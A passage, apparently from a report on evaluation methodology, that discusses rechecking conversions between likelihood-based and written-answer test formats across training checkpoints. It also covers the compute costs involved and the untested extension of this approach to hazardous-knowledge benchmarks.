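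The developer needs to recheck how the three formats relate whenever the training data or the stage of training changes. Running all three on the last checkpoint before the change and the first one after it takes about 13 hours at the same speeds. If the relationship between likelihood and written accuracy has changed, the developer has to fit a new conversion curve. Fitting a straight line to three checkpoints, as Hangya and colleagues did, would take about 18 hours of generation. Their checkpoints were consecutive, so tests 20 checkpoints apart would probably give worse forecasts.

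The largest gap in the evidence is on hazardous-knowledge tests. Hangya and colleagues tested no safety benchmarks because they considered their models too small to handle such tasks meaningfully. They note that larger or instruction-tuned models are more likely to have the necessary abilities, but that researchers would still have to find out whether the tasks can be turned into a format that takes less compute. The studies behind the schedule mostly used ordinary questions about trivia, science, mathematics and code. Before using the schedule on a hazardous-knowledge test, a developer should compare all three formats on several checkpoints of an earlier model. Some of those checkpoints should come from after safety training, when refusals could lower both reference likelihood and written accuracy even though the model still has the knowledge.
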